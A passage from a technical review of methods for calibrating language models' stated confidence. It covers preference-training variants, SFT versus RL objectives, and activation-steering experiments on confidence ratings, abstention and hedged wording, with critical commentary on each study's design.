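Here $R(y,c)$ is the reward for answer $y$ followed by rating $c$, $H$ is a random high rating and $L$ is a random low one. The loss trains the reward model to score the better answer $y_w$ higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the worse answer $y_l$ higher with a low rating than with a high one. The Llama reward model gave a higher reward to the low rating for 6% of worse answers before this correction and 62% after it.

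PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the rating from the answer, obtains a reward $r_0$ for the remaining text, and computes

$$r=r_0+w\,(r_0-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose an answer's reward is one point above average. A rating of 9 adds 0.8 to its reward, and a rating of 1 subtracts 0.8. If the answer's reward is one point below average, the signs reverse.

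Neither PPO-C nor PPO-M rewards a model for stating the correct probability. The adjustment in PPO-C is linear in $s$, so the best rating is always 0 or 10. Even if an answer is expected to be only slightly better than average, a rating of 10 gives the highest expected reward. With a quadratic penalty, $(s-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best rating for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be 7. PPO-M compares only high ratings with low ones and has no examples in the middle of the scale.

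Both methods still lowered ECE, because the original ratings were far too high. ECE was lower than with ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons for PPO-M and in all 24 for PPO-C, and accuracy never dropped by more than three percentage points. AUROC rose in only 13 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 for PPO-C. Mistral trained with PPO-M, for example, had an ECE of 0.011 on science questions but an AUROC of 0.51. It answered 89% of the questions correctly, so rating almost every answer about 9 would produce this result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the PPO model favoured a rating of 10 and the PPO-M model favoured 9.

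The third remedy, calibrated DPO (CDPO), adds the same two comparisons to the DPO loss. It starts from a model that has already undergone DPO and uses the implicit reward $\hat r$ in place of $R$. For two copies of one answer, the difference in implicit reward simplifies to

$$\hat r(y,H)-\hat r(y,L)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(H\mid x,y)}{\pi_\theta(L\mid x,y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(H\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L\mid x,y)}\right]$$

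The probability of the answer cancels, so the added terms reward only a change in the rating that follows it. This is useful on contested questions, where a developer wants to change confidence without changing stance. However, the stance could also change, because the update changes weights that the model uses to choose its answers.

The table below gives results for common-sense questions with direct answers, where some gains were unusually large. PPO-C cut Llama's ECE by 74% and CDPO cut Mistral's by 71%, compared with 19% and 40% on professional-knowledge questions. "DPO, more data" is ordinary DPO on the better and worse answers that CDPO used, without CDPO's added terms.

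| Model | Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.177 | 0.574 | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, more data | 0.116 | 0.549 | 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | CDPO | 0.051 | 0.617 | 76.7% |

Across both models, CDPO lowered ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons with the original DPO models and raised AUROC in all 24, so it improved the ranking of answers as well as the average rating. The exception was Mistral's direct answers to science questions, where ECE was 0.097 with CDPO, 0.085 with the original model and 0.015 with ordinary DPO on more data. CDPO could also reduce accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy on an object-counting task fell from 64.8% to 56.7% with CDPO and to 62.1% with ordinary DPO on more data.

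None of the three methods needs an answer key, because the labels come from human preferences. A developer could use them on contested questions, but the methods would teach a model to be confident in the answers that annotators like. If most annotators preferred answers that attribute the Bronze Age collapse to drought, the model would learn to rate those answers highly, regardless of the evidence.

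### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its target from the model's own probabilities. The researchers had a model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a percentage, then recorded the probability it had given that letter. If the model wrote "B, 95%" but gave B a probability of 62%, the preferred answer in the training pair was "B, 62%" and the rejected one was "B, 95%". They built 9,348 such pairs for each model and trained with a variant of the DPO loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, which limits overfitting.

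The method worked on one of three models, Gemma 2 9B, where the average gap between stated and internal confidence fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points and the rank correlation between them rose from 0.34 to 0.42. The gap grew from 23 to 49 points in Mistral 7B and from 39 to 44 in Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma also improved on two question sets that the training pairs didn't include. However, most of its stated and internal confidence values were between 90% and 100% before training, so Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues note that the pairs may simply have reinforced a tendency to write high numbers.

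After training, Mistral stated a confidence between 40% and 50% on most questions, and Llama's stated confidence moved towards the 0% to 50% range. Both models' internal confidence rose at the same time. The target numbers in the pairs came from the original models, so they were out of date once training had changed the internal values, but this doesn't explain why stated confidence fell so far. The pairs may have taught the models to avoid the high numbers in the rejected answers more than to produce the right replacements, since a preference loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two texts.

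Training also changed which answers the models gave. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 32.8% to 21.0%, while Llama's accuracy on elementary science questions rose from 47.1% to 64.0%. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the training pairs may reduce accuracy. But the same answer letter appears in both halves of each pair, so its probability largely cancels from the loss, as it does in CDPO's added terms. The changes in accuracy seem more likely to be a side effect of changing shared weights. Training on confidence could shift a model's stance on a contested question in the same way, even when both answers in every pair take the same side.

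Agreement between stated and internal confidence doesn't guarantee calibration. A model whose internal and stated confidence are both 95% on every answer has an ECE of 0.35 if 60% of its answers are right. Gemma probably had much the same problem on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy after training was 60.9% but its stated confidence was still mostly very high. On a contested question, the method could make a model report accurately how strongly it leans towards one side, but that leaning might reflect which view is more common in the training text.

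### Whether the algorithm or its target causes overconfidence

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the training objective determines how well a model is calibrated. They measure confidence from token probabilities, not from a number the model writes. For tasks with fixed labels, they divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the labels. For open-ended answers, they ask the model "Is this answer correct?" and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

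An example with two possible labels illustrates their argument. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions whose answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. SFT minimizes the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over the correct answers $y$, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives A a probability of $p$ has an expected reward of $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$. This is highest at $p=1$, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though A is wrong in 30% of cases.

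To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps with each of three methods: SFT, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They used the same 35,000 examples from tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. The averages over seven tasks were:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
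| None added | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT was clearly the best of the three at calibrating the model, but GRPO and DPO also lowered its ECE, so the results don't show that they made it more overconfident. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, which may have caused much of its overconfidence, but the experiment didn't include a version from before that stage. The theoretical argument also covers PPO, which the experiment didn't test. The only average that got worse was DPO's AUROC, and much of the drop came from mathematics problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

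Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. This can explain most of the average change, but not the result for trivia questions without supporting documents, where DPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy fell by about a point. After DPO, the model gave near-zero confidence to more of its answers, many of them wrong, so the training changed confidence as well as accuracy.

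The value of $\beta$ accounts for part of the difference between DPO and SFT, because it sets where the DPO loss is lowest when the labels are mixed. In the example with two labels, suppose that the frozen copy gives A and B equal probabilities and that the correct label is the preferred one in each pair. The DPO loss is then lowest when the odds of A to B are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the model gives A a calibrated probability of 70%, and the DPO loss is identical to the SFT loss. With $\beta=0.05$, which Xie and colleagues used, the odds are about 23 million to 1. Training pushes the model towards these odds but may stop well short of them.

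The choice of pairs matters as well. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected answer was an empty string, so these pairs taught the model to prefer an answer to silence and contained no contrast between right and wrong solutions. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) describes a more informative design, CRew-DPO. It samples several solutions to each problem, matches correct with incorrect ones, and keeps the pairs in which the model's confidence in the two differs most. The designs compare as follows:

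| Method | Preferred text | Rejected text | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPO's added terms, Leng and colleagues | Better answer rated high, or worse answer rated low | Same answer with the opposite rating | Human preferences |
| Direct Confidence Alignment, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues | Model's answer with its internal confidence as the number | Same answer with the number it first wrote | Model's own probabilities |
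| DPO, Xie and colleagues | Correct label or solution | Random wrong label or empty text | Answer key |
| CRew-DPO, *Confidence as a Reward* | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | Answer key |

CDPO's success is compatible with the DPO model's poor calibration in this experiment, because the two studies measured different things. CDPO changes the number the model writes. A model can write "7" with a token probability of 0.99, so sharper token probabilities don't rule out moderate ratings.

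SFT alone isn't enough either. After general SFT, Mistral's stated ratings had an ECE of 0.163 on the common-sense questions, far above the 0.051 that CDPO reached. By contrast, the SFT data of Xie and colleagues paired right and wrong answers with the matching "Yes" or "No", which trained the same judgement that their measure uses. Reinforcement learning can also work when the reward covers confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a method called DCPO to train models to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each answer. DCPO improved calibration in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B while keeping accuracy competitive or improving it. These results suggest that the target of training, including how strongly the loss pushes towards it, matters more than the type of algorithm.

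Two methods from 2024 trained models to convey calibrated confidence through their wording. LACIE built DPO pairs using a second model as a listener that accepted or rejected each answer. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, so it encouraged tentative wording only when the answer was wrong. Linguistic calibration used reinforcement learning on longer passages and rewarded statements of confidence that let a reader make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. Both methods need questions with known answers.

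For contested questions, the two-label example suggests that experts' votes could replace the answer key. If 70% of historians chose drought and 30% chose invasion, SFT on their individual votes would push the model towards giving drought a 70% probability. The model would then be calibrated to the spread of expert opinion, but it might still state its answer as flatly as before, because this training wouldn't cover wording or ratings.

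### Word preferences that change how a model writes code

Preference tuning can also change signs of confidence when the preference pairs have nothing to do with confidence. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, first looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed at its task. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only with +1 or −1. They took the next paragraph after the assistant had worked out the rule and located the point where that paragraph satisfies it. The value axis is the average activation after this point minus the average before it, the same kind of mean difference used in CAA.

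The axis was related to confidence outside the game. On competition mathematics problems, activations pointed further along it in responses that called the model's solution correct than in responses that called it incorrect. Adding the axis to the residual stream made the model more likely to predict success and less likely to interrupt its reasoning with "Wait" or "Actually". In programming tasks, this addition led to shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints, which are optional notes on the kind of data a function accepts.

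Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick one target word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The share of trials in which a model picked its target word rose from 27% to 88%. Before training, the target word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21% of trials, about the rate expected by chance. After training, this share was 36%, and it had risen for 44 of the 50 words. Training also raised the reading for the target word in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as for control words.

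For the coding test, Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of these models 225 programming problems and asked them to use a certain word in the names of functions and variables. When DPO had trained the models to prefer that word, they wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints. Control words had little effect. In about ten models trained to avoid a word, using that word made the code longer.

It is less certain that the change was in confidence. Short code with few comments can be a sign of confidence, but it can also be just a terse style. The DPO training used one-word answers, so it may have linked the preferred word to brief answers and the avoided word to longer ones. Asking the models how likely their code was to work would help distinguish the two explanations. So would subtracting the value axis while they write, to see whether the comments return.

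Jiang and colleagues measured the value axis on about 57,000 real user prompts, at the last token before the answer. In the released model, politically sensitive prompts were least common among those with the highest readings, and "is Taiwan China?" was among the prompts with the lowest. The base model, from before post-training, showed no such pattern. Post-training apparently made this internal signal depend on the topic, a first step towards selectivity. But requests for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* also had very low readings, so a low value doesn't specifically indicate a dispute. The readings were also taken before the model had written anything, so they don't show whether its political answers were more hedged.

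### Tracing a trained effect to an internal change

A good control condition can show that training caused a change in a model's ratings on the same prompts, but not which internal change was responsible. Suppose a model rated a wrong answer 10 before CDPO and rates it 6 afterwards. Training may have changed the model's internal assessment of the answer, or only how later layers turn that assessment into a digit. Both changes produce the same text on this question, but a changed assessment might also make the model's essays more cautious, while a change in how later layers produce the digit would affect only the ratings.

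Comparing activations before and after training doesn't show which internal change altered the confidence rating, because LoRA typically changes matrices throughout the network and many quantities move together. In Direct Confidence Alignment, stated confidence, internal confidence and accuracy all changed in two of the three models, although the answers in each preference pair differed only in the stated confidence number. A more direct test is to copy activations from the trained model into the original one at a single layer. If the original model's rating then drops from 10 to 6, the activations at that layer carry enough of the change to produce the new rating.

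## Intervention experiments on numerical confidence reports

Researchers can also change a model's confidence rating without training, by changing its activations while it runs. In most such experiments, they first look for activations that differ between answers the model gives high and low confidence ratings. They then change those activations by adding a vector, overwriting them with an average, or replacing them with activations from another question. Finally, they check whether the rating changes, or whether the model declines to answer more or less often.

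A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from activations. It can carry out the first step, but it may also detect information that the language model never uses.

### Where a confidence rating comes from

Suppose a model has answered "drought" to the question about the Bronze Age collapse and is then asked to rate its confidence. It could compute a rating from scratch by attending to the question and answer again, or it could retrieve an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers.

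Gemma first answered each question in a few words. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break, the rating instructions and the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model had to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Activations at a token can't depend on later tokens, so those at the line break can't depend on the rating instructions.

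To build steering vectors, the researchers recorded the residual stream on 3,000 separate questions. They selected 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the second group's mean activation from the first's. All 50 answers were right, so the vector doesn't simply encode correctness. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's norm at each layer and multiplied it by 2 or 5, which gives a shift of 6% or 15% of the norm. They then added or subtracted it on 200 new questions for each combination of layer and token position. Half of these questions had received high ratings and half low ones. The results depended heavily on position:

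| Token where the vector was added | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear effect |
| Line break after the answer | Clear effect, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Next token after the line break | None |
| Earlier colon in the rating instructions | None |
| Final colon, where the model writes the rating | Clear effect, strongest at layers 30–35 |

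Steering takes effect in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon. This suggests that the model stores an assessment at the line break and that later layers copy it to the colon. If the model computed its confidence only after the line break, steering there should do nothing.

However, the line break might store the answer, and the model might compute the rating from it later. To rule this out, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues swapped the line-break activations between questions. A question's rating fell when it received activations from a question with a lower rating, and rose when it received them from one with a higher rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect. The line break therefore carries information about confidence that affects the rating even when the question and answer are different.

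The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. The model therefore doesn't seem to compute the rating afresh at the colon.

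However, much of the information about the answer normally reaches the rating through tokens other than the line break. With the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when the researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to the answer, and 40% still changed when they let only the line break attend to it. In another test, they scrambled the answer, which reduced the rating to the lowest label. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 then recovered only 24% of the lost confidence.

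They conclude that the model assesses its answers automatically, before it has any sign that someone will ask for a rating. The design doesn't quite establish this, because the second prompt begins by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which may already suggest an evaluation. A stronger test would ask for a rating without warning in an ordinary conversation.

A large vector could disrupt the model, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of steering at the line break, because a shift of about the same size had no effect at the next token. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues write that their interventions kept activations within the natural range, but their figures support this only for the smaller multiplier. At the line break, activations from different questions usually had a cosine similarity between 0.998 and 1.000. With the larger multiplier,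 the similarity between steered and original activations was 0.992 to 0.994.

A probe could also predict the rating from activations at that next token, but steering there had no effect, so probe results need a causal check. In the same study, six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in ratings. The line-break activations explained a further 38%, so they contain information about the ratings that those measures miss. A vector built from ratings may therefore have little effect on token probabilities, the usual measure of internal confidence.

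The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker there. Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Swapping activations at the line break changed its ratings, but overwriting them with an average did not. Probes found similar information at the end of the reasoning text, which the model could attend to directly from the final colon.

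### Components that raise the rating

The Gemma experiments locate the rating at particular tokens but don't explain why ratings tend to be too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate the ratings. They had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion parameters, answer a factual question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

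For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the right answer in its place. To measure how strongly the model favored a high rating, they took its average score for the first tokens of high numbers, such as 70 and 99, and subtracted its average score for those of low numbers, such as 0 and 30. They kept the questions for which inserting the right answer sharply reduced this difference. Then they estimated how much each feed-forward part and each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, contributed to the reduction.

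Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, they were mainly feed-forward components in the last third of the network, and eight of the top ten were the same for all three question sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the tendency to give high ratings by 74% to 79% in the four cases tested.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the outputs of the top ten components at the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote its rating. In one version, they overwrote the outputs with their average from the conversations with substituted answers. In the other, they subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the two versions of the conversation. They tested both on all the questions, including those that the models had answered correctly. The table gives the ECE:

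| Model | Question set | No change | Overwriting | Steering at the best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA (facts about named entities) | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | NQOpen (search queries) | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
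| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These reductions are large, but the best strength is the one with the lowest error on these same questions, so steering looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. Stronger steering can also lower ECE while making the ratings less informative. For Llama on PopQA, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers hadn't changed, so the ratings had probably become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

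Platt scaling did better than steering in all four cases that Zhao and colleagues compared, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.008 and 0.036. It fits a curve to the finished ratings without changing the model. Steering is more useful here as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to correct ratings on factual questions.

It is less clear what the components respond to. In another test on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of text. The leaning towards high ratings fell by 8.5 points with the right answer, 8.2 with another wording of the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase of similar length. They conclude that the components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, correct or not.

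This test doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. If the information stored in the model favours its own wrong answer, it would be sensible for the model to rate all four replacements lower. This explanation is more likely because the researchers selected questions on which the right answer lowered the rating. When they analysed the questions on which the right answer raised the rating, they found a different set of components, with no overlap in the top ten.

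### Setting the rating from an estimate of accuracy

Subtracting the same vector for every answer mostly lowers the average confidence rating. Ratings become more informative only if the steering strength varies with how likely the model is to be right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) developed a method for this and tested it on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

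One linear probe, trained only on activations from before the model began to answer, predicted what share of 50 sampled answers to each question would be right. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

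Probes for accuracy and stated confidence can have orthogonal weights even if the model stores the two quantities in overlapping ways. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. They infer that the model contains information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

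The relation between the two directions depends on how researchers find them and on the task in the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as a difference between mean activations, as in CAA. The cosine similarity between these directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the confidence signal.

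But the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar describe taking their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal could therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem, or just from the different ending of the prompt. Recording activations before, during and after a written solution would be a better test.

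They derived their steering vector from eleven versions of the rating prompt. Most added a note, such as one telling the model it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for ratings below 25 from the mean for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing within a question removes the influence of its topic and difficulty but not that of the notes, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

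The vector had a large effect when added at every generated token. At the highest multiplier, 0.75, its length was three quarters of the average activation norm, far more than the 6% or 15% used in Gemma. On competition mathematics, the average ratings of the base models were:

| Model | Vector subtracted (−0.75) | No steering | Vector added (+0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
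| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

A vector built only from mathematics problems also changed confidence ratings on trivia and general-knowledge questions, although the effect was small in Qwen. Vectors from the base models changed ratings in the instruction-tuned versions too, but the ratings did not always shift gradually with steering strength. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the average rating was 87.8 without steering, 85.8 at a multiplier of −0.25 and 39.2 at −0.50.

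To set the rating for each question, Miao and Ungar first measured the average rating each multiplier produced on a separate set of questions. If the accuracy probe then predicted a 40% chance of success on a new question, they used the multiplier that had given an average rating of 40. On the mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar averaged 50 ratings per question, and a single rating would vary more.

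All the new information about accuracy comes from the probe, so a program could show the user the probe's estimate without steering the model. Steering would add something if it also made the model's prose or later decisions match the estimate, but the experiment measured only the numerical rating. Miao and Ungar found that stronger steering of confidence reduced accuracy when the model solved the problem and gave its rating in the same response, so their final method asks for the rating in a separate run.

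### Steering the decision to abstain

An intervention that also changes whether the model answers has affected more than the number it reports. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B using factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

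The researchers again compared two groups of 25 correctly answered questions. In one group, the model's probability for its best answer was far above its probability for abstaining, and in the other the gap was small. They then tested the resulting vector on 500 new questions, adding it at the last token of each prompt. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

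Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two extremes. The model answered about 60 more of every 100 questions, getting roughly 30 of them right and 29 wrong. The vector greatly changed how often the model answered, but the extra answers were only slightly less accurate than the others.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the four answers, which they describe as a change in confidence. They attribute another 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The shift in probability is limited evidence of a change in confidence, because the vector was derived from the same difference in probabilities that it then changed. The model always chose its most probable option, so any vector that made "5" (the option to abstain) less likely would reduce abstention, even if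 it had nothing to do with confidence. Applying the vector to a prompt without option 5 and asking for a confidence rating would help show whether it changes confidence or only the probability of choosing "5".

Kumaran's later experiments avoid much of this problem because the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain come from separate prompts. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. These activations came before the prompt about abstaining, so they couldn't reflect its wording.

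Stated confidence and token probabilities overlap, so a vector built from either could change behaviour through what they have in common. Kumaran separated the vectors for the two measures into a shared part and parts specific to each. Steering along the part specific to stated confidence still changed Gemma 4's later abstention. Because the vector came from the rating stage and the outcome was a separate choice, a common internal cause is more plausible here than in the experiment with option 5.

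In four models without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remaining variation still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Steering along the part specific to stated confidence may therefore change how ready a model is to stand by an answer without changing its evidence for it. This could help a developer who wants a model to state the same view less firmly on a contested question, but it could equally make a weakly supported view sound firm.

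### Conditions for an argued answer

All of these experiments used questions with answer keys and measured either a rating or a choice to abstain. The models had open weights and between 3 and 31 billion parameters. A simple extension would use the same short format for a different subject. Researchers could ask Gemma to rate a claim about the Bronze Age collapse and the opposite claim, adding the confidence vector at the line break after each. If both ratings rose, the vector would be increasing the model's readiness to commit to any claim.

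Steering at the line break after an answer could change the confidence rating that follows, but not the answer's wording, because the model has already written it. To change how confidently an essay is worded, such as how often it uses "clearly", the vector must act while the model is writing the essay. Miao and Ungar did steer every generated token, but in their main tests the model generated only a rating.

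The direction that controls a rating would also have to control phrases such as "probably" and "the evidence suggests". The Gemma experiments give no evidence about this, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues checked the model's short answers and found no hedging. The vectors therefore came from answers with different ratings but equally plain wording.

Longer answers may also need changes at more than one place. An essay can express high confidence about when a city was destroyed and low confidence about who destroyed it, so a single stored assessment might not cover both claims. In Magistral, overwriting information about confidence at the line break left the ratings unchanged, which suggests that this information spreads through a long text.

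In most of the rating experiments, the prompt already contained the answer, so steering couldn't change it. In an essay, a vector that lowers confidence could lead the model to choose a different cause, or no cause, instead of giving the same view more cautiously. Researchers would also have to check separately whether the model takes the same position with and without steering.

Finally, the method needs a target for each question. Miao and Ungar trained their probe on the share of answers that were right. For contested questions, a probe could be trained on the share of experts who hold a view, but it would also have to predict that share for disputes outside its training data. The prediction could then set the steering strength, lowering confidence where experts are divided and leaving it unchanged where they agree.

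## Steering how firmly free-text answers are worded, and why it sometimes fails

A vector built from differences in wording is more likely to change a model's prose than one built from its ratings. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a vector from differences in wording and added it while the model was writing, to reduce confident hallucinations (false answers that sound certain).

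### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues define the verbal uncertainty (VU) of an answer by its effect on a listener:

$$\text{VU}(U\mid C)=1-\Pr(P\mid U,C)$$

Here $C$ is the question, $U$ is the wording of the answer, and $\Pr(P\mid U,C)$ is the probability that a listener would assign to the claim $P$ after hearing the answer. A judge model estimates VU from the wording. The example scores in its instructions are 0.2 for an answer that begins "I think", 0.4 for an answer with several hedges, and 1 for "I don't know".

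The researchers extracted the direction from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They asked each model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if unsure. Each question's VU was the judge's average score over several answers. Questions with a VU of at least 0.9 formed the unsure group, and those with a VU of 0.05 or less formed the sure group. At each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the question's last token over each group, subtracted the sure group's average from the unsure group's, and scaled the result to unit length.

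Even an answer with several hedges scores only about 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.9, so the unsure group must consist almost entirely of questions that the model declined to answer. The vector therefore points from plain answers towards "I don't know" more than from firm wording towards hedged wording. The two groups also contain different questions, whereas each CAA pair uses the same question, so the vector may partly encode how obscure a question is.

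Ji and colleagues applied the vector at every token in a band of middle and late layers (15 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B). Adding the vector raised VU and subtracting it lowered VU, and the change grew with the steering strength in all three models. A vector from TriviaQA also changed VU on the other two question sets.

A language model had labelled the groups and then scored the results, so both steps might have picked up some other property of the text. To check this, the researchers built a second vector for Llama without the judge, by measuring how similar each answer was to a list of typical expressions of doubt. This vector also raised and lowered VU.

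They wrote two such lists, one for personal ignorance, with phrases such as "I simply don't know", and one for open questions, with phrases such as "There's significant disagreement among experts". From the middle layers on, the two lists gave similar directions. If the same is true on contested questions, steering along this direction couldn't control whether the model says "I'm not sure" or "historians disagree". But trivia questions seldom involve real disputes, so both lists may have picked out the same unanswered questions.

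### Setting the strength for each question

A constant push towards doubt would make correct answers vaguer too. Ji and colleagues therefore based the strength on semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

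where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give $\ln 10=2.30$. When asked when McDonald's sold one million burgers, Llama declined four times, gave a date in 1954 or 1955 three times, and gave three unrelated replies. The entropy is 1.42.

Semantic and verbal uncertainty were only moderately correlated, so the models' wording was often a poor guide to how consistent their answers were. Averaged over the three question sets, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.34 in the smaller models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, it was 0.05.

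The intervention aims to close this gap. For a question $x$, the steering strength is

$$\alpha(x)=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{SE}(x)}{\ln 10}-\text{VU}(x),\;0,\;\alpha_{\max}\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and a maximum chosen for each model. In the McDonald's example, the first term is 0.62. If the VU were 0.10, the strength would be 0.52. (The difference can't exceed 1, yet the maximum is 3 for one model and 4 for another, so the code probably rescales it.) When VU is already higher than semantic uncertainty, the strength is zero, so the method adds doubt but never removes it. It also acts only when a detector that combines the two measures predicts a hallucination.

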